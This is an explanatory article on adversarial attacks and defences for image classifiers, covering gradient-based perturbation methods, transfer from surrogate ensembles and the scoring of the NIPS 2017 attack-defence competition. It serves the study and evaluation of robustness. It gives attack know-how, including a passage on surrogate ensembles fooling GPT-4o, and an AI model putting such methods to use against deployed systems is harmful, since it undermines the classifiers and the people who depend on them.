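# Evaluating adversarial attacks and defences against unknown classifiers

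## Attacking a classifier one cannot see

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Most research on attacking such programs concerns neural networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "pug" and "viaduct". The network receives a picture as a list of the red, green and blue values of every pixel. From these it computes a score for each category, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the category with the highest probability. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that it labels correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a clean accuracy of about 78% for Inception v3, a Google network that appears throughout this literature.

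A network can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for tiny changes that would make AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, assign a chosen label, and got it to classify a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. When the researchers added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, classification accuracy was still 51%, while deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%.

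A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. A defence is a classifier, together with any cleaning of its inputs, built to keep giving the right label despite attacks.

### The perturbation budget

If attackers could change an image without limit, they could trivially succeed by replacing it with a picture of something else. The usual limit caps the change to each pixel value separately. Researchers call this cap the perturbation budget and write it as ε.

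Colour values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16 out of 255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136, while a red value of 250 may fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. The same limit applies to each red, green and blue value in every pixel, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

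The figure of 16 rests on a judgement about human eyesight. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried budgets from 2 to 128, then kept to 16 or below because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. Other work measures the change differently, for instance by its root mean square over the whole picture, and results under the two measures can't be compared directly. Neither measure describes what a real attacker would settle for. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that such caps match real threats poorly, but defend them as a precise exercise because a classifier that fails under a small cap will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

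### What the attacker knows

Google Brain researchers organised a competition between attacks and defences at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. Their report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge, called white-box access, has the network's architecture and all its parameters. An attacker restricted to queries has neither, but can submit pictures and observe the classifier's answers, which is enough to train an imitation of the target or to search for a working change by trial and error. An attacker with neither parameters nor queries must alter the pictures in advance and hope that they fool whichever classifier is used. Here, "unknown classifier" means a target that the attacker can neither inspect nor query, unless queries are expressly allowed.

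Security researchers have long objected to testing defences this way. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century maxim of cryptography, and assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They point out that a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand an ignorant one, but that one tested only against ignorant attackers may fall at once to somebody who has read its code. This seems right as a rule for claims of security, but it leaves open how much damage an attacker can do without inside knowledge. That depends first of all on how attacks work when the attacker has such knowledge.

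### Following the gradient

During training, a number called the loss measures how badly a network's output fits the correct label. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label, so it is near zero when this probability is close to 1, and large when the network gives nearly all the probability to a wrong label. The training program repeatedly calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

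An attacker leaves the parameters alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack of a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its true label, J the loss and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only whether each component of the gradient is positive or negative. Every pixel value therefore moves by the whole budget, upwards where an increase would raise the loss and downwards where a decrease would. (Any value that leaves the range from 0 to 255 goes back to the nearest end of it.)

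Goodfellow and his co-authors explain why such small shifts matter using a classifier that only multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input's shift stays fixed. With 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, weights all of size 0.01, and a limit of 16/255, the coordinated shift changes the sum by about 94. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change it by about 0.24. Deep networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but on this account they behave enough like them over short distances for the same reasoning to apply.

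The single step takes little computation, as its designers intended. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that they did not design it to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. It also fails fairly often. On Inception v3 it produced error rates of only 63% to 69% at budgets between 2 and 32, even with full knowledge of the network. The gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original picture, and a step of the full budget can overshoot that region.

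The remedy in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* is to take many short steps and recalculate the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)) }

The step size α is small. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step, and their rule gives 20 steps for a budget ε of 16. Those steps could move a value 20 away from its original, so after each one the Clip operation pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 255.

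A targeted attack needs two alterations to these formulas. The attacker puts the desired label t in place of the true label y, and subtracts the step instead of adding it:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

Adding a step raises the loss for the true label, which makes the classifier less likely to choose it but doesn't favour any particular alternative. Subtracting a step instead lowers the loss for the target label t and so makes t more probable. The iterated version also takes a minus sign before α. Kurakin and his co-authors used a target because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. For each picture, they targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, and with repeated steps the network misclassified more than 99% of the resulting images.

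### Transfer and surrogates

All of this requires the gradient of the network under attack, which an attacker facing an unknown classifier does not have. The attacker can instead obtain or train another classifier for the same task, called a surrogate, attack it with full knowledge, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the real target. An adversarial example transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker built it against.

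One of the odder findings of Szegedy and colleagues was that adversarial examples transfer between models. The digits they altered to fool one network also fooled networks with other architectures, and even networks trained on a separate half of the training data. Across the pairs of models in their main table, the error rate on transferred examples ranged from 2% to 87%.

An attack that fools the surrogate more reliably may not transfer better. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues attacked one copy of Inception v3 at a budget of 16 and tried the resulting images on a second copy, which differed only in its random initialisation and the order of its training images. Of the single-step images that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for the iterated method and 13% for the iterated method aimed at the least likely label. Kurakin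 and colleagues suspected that repeated steps exploit quirks of one model's parameters.

The size of that gap depends on which images are counted, because these percentages leave out every altered image that failed to fool the surrogate. When all the altered images are included, the second copy's error rate is about the same for the single-step and iterated methods, at 52% and 51%. It is 32% for the least-likely-label attack, part of which is the network's ordinary error rate on clean images. The paper's advice that single-step attacks are best against an unseen target therefore had weaker support than its main table suggests, and later iterated attacks that average the gradient over successive steps outperform single-step ones.

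Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same simple linear classifier, so a direction that harms one harms the rest. Some evidence from handwritten digits supported this. When a deep network and a much simpler linear one both misclassified an adversarial example, they agreed on the wrong label 84.6% of the time. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared the gradients of five large networks on ImageNet and found them almost perpendicular to one another, which is hard to reconcile with a shared harmful direction. But when they plotted where each network stops giving the right label, on a flat slice through the space around one example image, the boundaries lay close together. Different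 networks may therefore err in much the same regions even though their gradients point in different directions.

An attacker can rely less on the peculiarities of one surrogate by attacking several at once, averaging their outputs or losses and following the gradient of the average. A change that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one, so it is more likely to fool an unknown classifier. Liu and colleagues tested this with five networks, leaving out each in turn and attacking the other four together. Non-targeted examples built on a single surrogate had reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Examples built on four surrogates reduced the left-out network's accuracy to between 0% and 6%, even though the images were less distorted.

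Their targeted results are more striking but harder to interpret. The share of the 100 images that received the attacker's chosen label on an unseen network rose from at most 4% with one surrogate to between 11% and 46% with four. However, the images made with four surrogates were also about a third more distorted. Extra distortion alone had not helped the single-surrogate attack, so the ensemble probably explains most of the increase, but the experiment does not separate the two effects exactly.

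How far does adding surrogates go? Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran targeted attacks with between 1 and 64 surrogates at a budget of 8, and fitted the success rate on unseen networks with the formula

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α (no relation to the step size above) and C are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of T therefore buys about the same number of percentage points, which means that the sixty-fourth surrogate adds far less than the second. The authors liken surrogates to training data, and the unknown target to the test on which the attack must generalise. The analogy also suggests where the method may be weak, namely against targets unlike the surrogates. In the experiments that gave the formula, surrogates and targets alike were publicly available networks trained on ImageNet.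 When the researchers tried pictures built on such surrogates against three models that describe images in words, success still rose with T, but those models resisted better than the image classifiers had, and the results varied a good deal from one model and one target label to another. The kind of surrogate matters too: for the attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, they used surrogates that had learned from images paired with text. There is a mechanical snag as well: with many surrogates the individual gradients can cancel until their plain average is close to zero and the attack stalls, so that large ensembles need an optimiser that reconciles conflicting gradients.

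### Judging one's own proposal

When an attack fails against a defence, either the defence is strong or the attack is weak, and the failure looks the same in both cases. The 2017 organisers gave this as their reason for holding a competition. Kurakin and colleagues observe that someone who proposes a new attack cannot easily tell whether it is powerful or whether they implemented the defence badly. Similarly, someone who proposes a new defence may get a good result only because the test left out the right attack.

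In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean pictures and single-step adversarial examples. At a perturbation budget of 16, the trained network correctly labelled 73.9% of single-step examples, compared with 29.5% for a network trained normally. Against the iterated least-likely-label attack at the same budget, it scored only 1.5%. Testing with single-step examples alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was. In another run, which used the fast gradient sign method in both training and testing, the network did better on attacked pictures (87.0%) than on clean ones (76.6%). That method uses the true label to compute its change to the picture, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the pattern that each label produces.

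The near-perfect non-targeted transfer in the 2016 experiments also calls for caution, because it may overstate how easily attacks transfer. None of the five networks had any defence, and three came from a single family of architectures.

Carlini and colleagues report that the evaluations of most published defences soon prove faulty, and they urge researchers to try as hard to break their own defences as they did to build them. This is sound advice, but researchers would much rather see their own defences hold. The organisers of the NIPS 2017 competition instead had independent teams write the attacks and the defences, each with a reason to beat the other. They accepted that the outcome would be less conclusive than a mathematical proof of robustness, which is hard to obtain for deep networks.

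## What each score counts

A contest between attacks and defences produces many individual results, each the label that one classifier gave to one altered picture, and these must be combined into one score per team. In 2017 Kurakin and colleagues ran every attack on every picture and passed the altered pictures to every defence. For each result, the attack earned a point if it succeeded, and the defence earned a point if it gave the correct label. These two rules are exact opposites only for non-targeted attacks.

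### The formulas of 2017

Written as averages, the rules are:

Non-targeted attack a: (1 / |D|N) · Σ(d in D) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

Targeted attack a: (1 / |D|N) · Σ(d in D) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ ]

Defence d: (1 / |A|N) · Σ(a in A) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

N is the number of pictures. Iₖ is the k-th picture, yₖ is its true label and tₖ is its target label, which the organisers supplied in this competition. Attack a returns the altered picture a(Iₖ), or a(Iₖ, tₖ) if it is a targeted attack, which also receives the target. Defence d gives that picture the label d(…). Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so each pair adds one point or none. D is the set of defences that count towards an attack's score. A is the set of attacks, both targeted and non-targeted, that count towards a defence's score. |D| and |A| are the sizes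 of these sets. Each Σ adds up points over the opponents or over the pictures. With 100 defences and 5,000 pictures, an attack could win at most 500,000 points, and dividing its total by |D|N gives a score between 0 and 1.

Programs crash and run out of time, so the formulas need a rule for missing answers. A defence that gave no answer received a null label, which never equals the true label, so it lost the point. If an attack failed to produce a picture, the organisers treated the defence's answer as correct, and the attack scored nothing. They also removed from D every defence that failed on any input, and from A every attack that did. Otherwise, a non-targeted attack could have won points with pictures that made a defence crash, because the null label would have counted as a wrong answer.

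Now take a single picture of a dog, with "truck" as its target label, and suppose that a defence labels the altered picture "cat". A non-targeted attack that made this picture has succeeded. A targeted attack that made it has failed, because a cat is not a truck. The defence has failed in either case. The possible outcomes are these:

| Defence's output | Point for a non-targeted attack | Point for a targeted attack | Point for the defence |
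|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (the true label) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat (another wrong label) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck (the target) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the non-targeted attack's point and the defence's point add up to one, so their averages over all pictures do too. If a non-targeted attack fools a defence on 30% of the pictures, the defence's accuracy against that attack is 70%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) likewise notes that success rates over all samples carry the same information as a defence's accuracy. The final scores of an attack and a defence need not add up to one, however, because the organisers averaged the attack's score over all defences and the defence's score over all attacks, including the targeted ones.

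A targeted attack and a defence both score zero on a picture when the defence gives it a wrong label other than the target. Over many pictures, the targeted success rate, the defence's accuracy and the share of other wrong labels add up to 100%. If the attack hits its target on 10% of the pictures and the defence is right on 60%, the remaining 30% get some other wrong label. A low targeted score is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. Under the 2017 scoring, a targeted attack that made every defence label dogs as cats would have earned no points for those pictures if "cat" was never the target, but the defences would have lost points on all of them.

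### What chance alone would score

An ImageNet classifier can mislabel a picture in 999 ways, and a targeted attack succeeds with only one of them. If a classifier ignored the picture and picked one of the 1,000 labels uniformly at random, any non-targeted attack on it would succeed 99.9% of the time and any targeted attack 0.1% of the time, whatever the attacker did to the picture. Over 5,000 pictures, the non-targeted attack would score about 4,995 points and the targeted attack about 5.

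Nobody enters a competition with a random guesser, so a more useful baseline is an attack that hands every picture back unchanged. Against Inception v3, with its clean accuracy of about 78%, the do-nothing attack would collect about 22% under the non-targeted formula of 2017. Its targeted score depends on how the targets are chosen. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, drew each target at random from the 999 wrong labels, so whichever wrong label the classifier gives has one chance in 999 of being the target. The do-nothing attack can then expect a targeted score of 22% divided by 999, or about 0.02%. (Targets that resemble the true label, such as one breed of dog for another, would raise this figure, since a classifier's natural mistakes tend to fall on similar things.)

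The same success rate means very different things under the two formulas. When targets are random, an attack with a targeted success rate of 5% on this network caused almost all of those successes, whereas an attack with a non-targeted rate of 25% may have caused very few of the misclassifications counted.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

The do-nothing attack scores 22% because the non-targeted formula adds a point for every wrong final label, including labels that were wrong before the attack. This matters most when comparing classifiers with different clean accuracies.

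In an invented example, defences P and Q classify the same 1,000 clean pictures. P labels 950 correctly and Q labels 700. An attack then fools each defence on one fifth of the pictures it had labelled correctly, which is 190 pictures for P and 140 for Q. If the pictures they had mislabelled stay mislabelled, then under the 2017 formula the attack scores (50 + 190) / 1,000 = 24% against P and (300 + 140) / 1,000 = 44% against Q. It looks nearly twice as effective against Q, though it fooled both defences on the same proportion of correctly labelled pictures, and fooled Q on fewer pictures.

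Dong and colleagues avoid this by counting non-targeted success only over the pictures that the classifier labelled correctly to begin with:

success rate = (1 / M) · Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(Iₖ) = yₖ and d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

where M is the number of pictures for which d(Iₖ) = yₖ. The attack now scores 190/950 against P and 140/700 against Q, which is 20% in both cases, and the do-nothing attack scores zero. If c is the clean accuracy and s the success rate under this formula, the 2017 score is (1 − c) + c·s, as long as clean errors stay errors. For targeted attacks Dong and colleagues count all N pictures, which does little harm with random targets because the credit for clean errors is so small.

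Because of the restricted count, Q's accuracy under attack, 56% (560 out of 1,000), and the attack's success rate, 20%, don't add up to 100%. They would do so only if the clean accuracy were 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. *RobustBlack* compares attacks by success rate, arguing that a defence's accuracy under attack reflects its accuracy beforehand as much as its resistance, and so doesn't clearly measure what the attack achieved.

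The restricted count can be misleading when judging a defence, though. Suppose defence R has a clean accuracy of 95% and loses 30% of its correct answers under attack, while defence S starts at 70% and loses only 10%. R ends with 66.5% of all pictures right and S with 63%. S does much better by the restricted count, but R is still the better choice for somebody who depends on correct labels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports both quantities and notes that accuracy under attack depends on clean accuracy and resistance together. A defence's score should therefore include clean errors while an attack's score leaves them out, which is impossible if the two scores always add up to one.

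The eight ImageNet classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested, seven of them with some defence, had clean accuracies between 49.0% and 78.0%, so an attack that did nothing would have scored between 22% and 51% against them under the 2017 formula. This unearned credit was probably smaller in the competition itself, because Kurakin and colleagues labelled their new pictures with an existing ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. That method favours pictures that an ordinary network gets right, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular team's defence classified them correctly.

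*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still counts every misclassification as a success, which can make a hardened network look more vulnerable than an undefended one. With one surrogate and a budget of 16, the plain iterated attack scored 7.5% against ViT, an undefended network, but 39.7% against a network hardened by training on adversarial examples. Two other attacks scored almost the same on the hardened network: the single-step attack scored 40.0%, and the iterated attack with momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, scored 40.6%. On the undefended Inception v3, the three attacks' scores ranged from 17.7% to 37.4%. Most of the attacks designed to be targeted scored 0.2% or less on the hardened network. The most likely explanation is that most of the 40% consists of mistakes the hardened network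 makes even without an attack. This inference is plausible because the two lowest clean accuracies among the ImageNet networks that Dong and colleagues classed as robustly trained were 49.0% and 64.3%.

When only correctly labelled pictures count, each classifier is scored on a different set. P's rate covers 950 pictures and Q's covers 700, probably the easier ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, therefore keep only pictures that every system in the comparison labels correctly before the attack. Every classifier then has a clean accuracy of 100% on these pictures, so both ways of counting agree, and success and accuracy add up to one again. However, the resulting set is tilted towards easy pictures, and in a large competition it could also be very small. If each of 100 defences got a different random 5% of the pictures wrong,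 only about 0.6% would remain, or 30 out of 5,000. Real classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong, so more would remain, but a single bad defence could still remove a large part of the set.

They argue that a non-targeted score can overstate an attack's strength even on pictures that every network had classified correctly. At a budget of 16, the alteration may damage the picture so much that many networks get it wrong without sharing any particular weakness. As evidence, they report that an ordinary iterated attack with an undefended surrogate fooled three other undefended networks only 6.2% of the time on average, while the same attack with a hardened surrogate fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time. This shows that the choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. It is weaker evidence that the pictures were spoiled, since a hardened surrogate may also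 lead the attacker to weaknesses that the other networks really share.

Carlini and colleagues mention that some papers call an altered picture adversarial whenever the classifier labels it differently from the original. By that definition, an attack succeeds even if it corrects a mistake, such as by changing the label on a picture of a dog from "cat" to "dog". Two papers can therefore report success rates for the same attack on the same classifier that measure different things.

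### What each side claims

Someone who proposes an attack on unknown classifiers claims that it will fool many of them. The attack's average success rate over a varied set of defences is a reasonable estimate of how well it does this. One classifier that resists the attack does not refute the claim.

A defence comes with a much stronger claim, that no permitted attack gets through, so a single successful attack disproves it. A 70% success rate that would be good for an attack is therefore bad for a defence. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because its proponent has to show that no successful attack exists.

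*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that turns the strong claim into a rule. A defence has to tell birds from bicycles, but may decline to answer when unsure. One confident mistake on a picture that human judges unanimously find clear breaks the defence, no matter how many other attacks failed. The main prize goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days.

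Nearly every defence fails by that standard, so researchers measure how badly it fails with a graded version of the claim, called robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* defines this as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. One successful attack therefore refutes the claim for only one picture. Making no change is also permitted, so a picture that the defence mislabels when clean counts as a failure, as it should for this score.

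There are too many permitted changes to check them all. At a budget of 16, for example, each colour value in a picture can end up at as many as 33 different levels. Testers run attacks instead, but a failed attack may only have been weak, so any accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) states that a score against a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that the attacker would find adversarial examples if they existed.

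A defence's average score would be the right figure for someone who faced attacks in the same proportions as the pool. Carlini and colleagues accept that a person protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders who cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from one who wants to know the worst that can happen to a self-driving car. But attackers read each other's work and will adopt an attack that turns out to do well, so an average over last year's mixture no longer reflects the attacks in use.

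### Three ways to add up the results

The defence formula of 2017 gives the mean score, in which every attack and every picture weighs the same. After the competition Kurakin and colleagues also computed a worst score for each defence, which uses only the attack that did it the most damage:

worst-opponent score of defence d = (1/N) · min(a in A) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here one first counts the correct answers against each attack separately, and "min" then picks the smallest count. The corresponding score for a non-targeted attack takes the defence that resisted it best:

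worst-opponent score of attack a = (1/N) · min(d in D) Σ(k = 1 to N) [ d(a(Iₖ)) ≠ yₖ ]

The worst-opponent score is more useful for defences than for attacks, though the two formulas look alike. For a defence, it comes close to measuring what the defence is claimed to do. For an attack, it shows whether some defence in the pool can stop it, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure how dangerous the attack is. An attack that fooled 99 defences on every picture and failed completely against the hundredth would have a mean score of 99% and a worst-opponent score of zero, yet it would still be dangerous to anyone using one of the 99. The organisers left this score out for targeted attacks because it was zero for every one of them.

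Carlini and colleagues recommend a stricter score for defences, the per-image worst case:

per-image worst case of defence d = (1/N) · Σ(k = 1 to N) min(a in A) [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The only change is that "min" is now inside the sum over pictures. A picture now adds to the score only if the defence labels it correctly under every attack in the pool, and the attack that causes a wrong label may differ from picture to picture.

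Suppose that there are 1,000 pictures and two attacks, X and Y. X fools the defence on the first 500 pictures and fails on the rest, while Y fails on the first 500 and fools it on the rest. The defence is right half of the time against either attack, so its worst-opponent score is 50%. Its per-image worst case is 0%, because there is no picture that it gets right under both. The table compares this with two other invented cases:

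| Attacks in the pool | Mean score | Worst-opponent score | Per-image worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y fool the defence on the same 500 pictures | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X and Y fool it on opposite halves | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| X and Y on opposite halves, plus eight attacks that never succeed | 90% | 50% | 0% |

Neither the worst-opponent score nor the mean score shows whether X and Y exploit the same weakness or two different ones. The mean also rises to 90% when useless attacks are added to the pool, so scores, and therefore ranks, depend partly on which attacks are entered. Adding attacks can only lower the other two scores or leave them unchanged. For any one defence, the mean is at least as high as the worst-opponent score, which is at least as high as the per-image worst-case score, because every image that survives all the attacks also survives the worst one.

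An attacker who may submit each picture only once, and who learns nothing about the result, does not know whether to use X or Y and will fool the defence about half of the time. With two tries per picture, the same attacker fools it on every picture, which gives the 0% in the second row. Whether this per-image worst case describes a real danger therefore depends on how many attempts the system allows. It is a valid test of the defence's claim however many are allowed, because each of the 1,000 pictures has a permitted alteration that fools the defence.

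Taking the worst result for each picture also settles a common dispute, in which one defence does better against attack X, another does better against attack Y, and both teams claim to have won. It gives each defence a single figure, and the figures can be compared provided that both defences face the same attacks under the same rules. All of these scores fix the budget in advance and count failures within it, whereas AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* scored attacks by how small a change they needed.

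Carlini and colleagues concede that accuracy against the worst single attack is often very close to the per-image figure. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, reports results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, at a budget of 8. One defence kept an accuracy of 61.74%, 59.54%, 60.12% and 66.63% against the four attacks taken singly, a mean of about 62.0%, and 59.53% against all of them together. The per-image worst case was therefore 0.01 percentage points, or one picture in 10,000, below the accuracy against the worst single attack. Among eight such defences, the largest gap was 0.24 points.

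These attacks all work on the defence itself, through its gradients or by querying it, so the strongest can fool it on nearly every picture that the others can. Attackers who face an unknown classifier work on surrogates instead, so which pictures they alter successfully depends on the surrogates as well as the defence. Two teams with different surrogates might well fool the same defence on different pictures, as X and Y do, and its worst-opponent score would then overstate its safety.

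## The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain announced its competition in May 2017 and ran it through Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. It had tracks for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, which the organisers ran on their own machines. Kurakin and colleagues gave the teams 1,000 pictures to practise on and kept 5,000 others secret for the final. Teams could enter three trial rounds in August and September to see how their programs did against everyone else's. Only the final round, with a deadline of 1 October, counted towards the ranking.

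### Running the programs

The organisers divided the secret pictures into 50 batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget at random for each batch. All attacks received the same batches and budgets but not the true labels, so a non-targeted attack had to start from a classifier's prediction.

Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per picture. The organisers stopped any program that ran over and started it on the next batch. This limit affected how attacks were designed, because each additional surrogate slows every gradient step. The winning non-targeted attack took ten steps on eight networks, while toshi-k, in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, reports taking 15 steps on three.

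If an attack changed a pixel value by more than the budget allowed, the organisers moved it to the nearest permitted value before passing the image to the defences, so attacks gained nothing by exceeding the budget. The defences then labelled the images in batches under the same time limit.

Accounts of the budgets differ. The algorithm that Kurakin and colleagues published draws each budget from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks of a successor contest, describe the 2017 budget in *CAAD 2018* as any whole number from 4 to 16, and one of the leading 2017 teams prepared its attack for all 13 values. Perhaps the rules allowed any value in the range and the organisers used only four. The average budget is 10 either way, so the competition's scores are not comparable with the many published results for a fixed budget of 16.

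### Entries and opponents

The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Not all of them served as opponents, because the organisers left out programs that had failed on any picture. For the leading entries, Kurakin and colleagues give both the raw points and the normalised score, and dividing one by the other gives the largest number of points that an entry could have won:

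Defences: 691,044 / 0.953164 ≈ 725,000 = 145 × 5,000

Non-targeted attacks: 410,363 / 0.781644 ≈ 525,000 = 105 × 5,000

The defences therefore faced 145 attacks that counted, and the attacks faced 105 defences. The best targeted attack's 211,161 points and score of 0.402211 also imply 105 defences. The team behind the second-placed defence wrote that it had faced 156 attacks, but 156 is the number entered. The other eleven attacks and two defences presumably crashed or ran out of time on at least one batch.

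If the entry counts cover every attack that the organisers used, at most 91 of the 145 attacks were non-targeted and at most 65 were targeted, so the number of targeted attacks was between 54 and 65. Attacks designed to produce one particular label would then account for between 37% and 45% of every defence's score. Such attacks also cause other errors, but usually fewer than non-targeted attacks do, as in the earlier experiment with two copies of Inception v3. The targeted attacks therefore probably raised the defences' averages.

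The raw points limit how large this effect can be. The winning defence lost 33,956 of its 725,000 points. The effect is largest if no targeted attack fooled it and only 80 of the 145 attacks were non-targeted, the lowest possible number. All the lost points then fall on 80 × 5,000 = 400,000 results, and its accuracy is 91.5% against non-targeted attacks alone, compared with 95.3% against all attacks. The mixture therefore does not explain the winner's high average. It may raise the averages of weaker defences more, since the same calculation lowers the accuracy of the organisers' baseline defence from 77.3% to 58.8%.

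### The scores

These are the five best defences, together with the one that had the highest worst-opponent score and the best of the organisers' baselines:

| Rank | Defence | Mean score | Worst-opponent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
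| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. Against one attack, however, its defence labelled only 592 of the 5,000 pictures correctly. Leaving out that attack would raise the defence's mean accuracy only to 95.9%. At most seven of the 145 attacks could have caused that many errors, because eight would have caused more than the defence made in total.

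Moraes's defence lost nearly three times as many points in total as TSAIL's, but no attack in the pool brought its accuracy below 53.6%. TSAIL's defence was the better choice for someone who expected the same mixture of attacks. Moraes's was much better against an attacker who could find out which attack worked best, though it would still have mislabelled almost half of the pictures.

Kurakin and colleagues conclude from the defences' high average scores that practical systems may achieve reasonable robustness against attackers without inside knowledge. They also conclude from the defences' low scores against their worst opponents that an adversary who finds the right images can still fool such systems. The first conclusion is weaker. It holds only if attackers do not learn which attack works best, but according to Sharma and colleagues, the 2017 teams had to publish their code.

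The leading non-targeted attacks were much closer together:

| Rank | Attack | Mean score | Worst-opponent score | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% | 448 |
| 44 | Baseline (single step) | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 |

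The top two attacks, by TSAIL and Sangxia Huang, finished only 2,514 points apart out of 525,000, about half of what an attack could win from a single defence. At least one defence held TSAIL's attack to 13.6%, whereas none held Huang's below 34.1%. Since their averages were so close, this is a fair reason to prefer Huang's attack, especially for testing an unfamiliar kind of defence.

On the targeted track, TSAIL scored 40.2%, Huang 36.9% and a team called FatFingers 36.8%. The best baseline, which followed the gradient towards the target for 20 steps, scored 20.0%.

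Very little of the attackers' success came from mistakes that the defences would have made anyway. Sharma and colleagues later ran the unaltered practice pictures through several of the classifiers. The error rate was 1.7% for TSAIL's defence, 2.9% for iyswim's, and 3.1% for an undefended Inception v3. An attack that left the pictures unchanged would have scored about 2% or 3% against these classifiers, far less than on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

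### The network inside most defences

The baseline in 56th place had been the best defence two months earlier. It was a single Inception ResNet v2 network, hardened by ensemble adversarial training.

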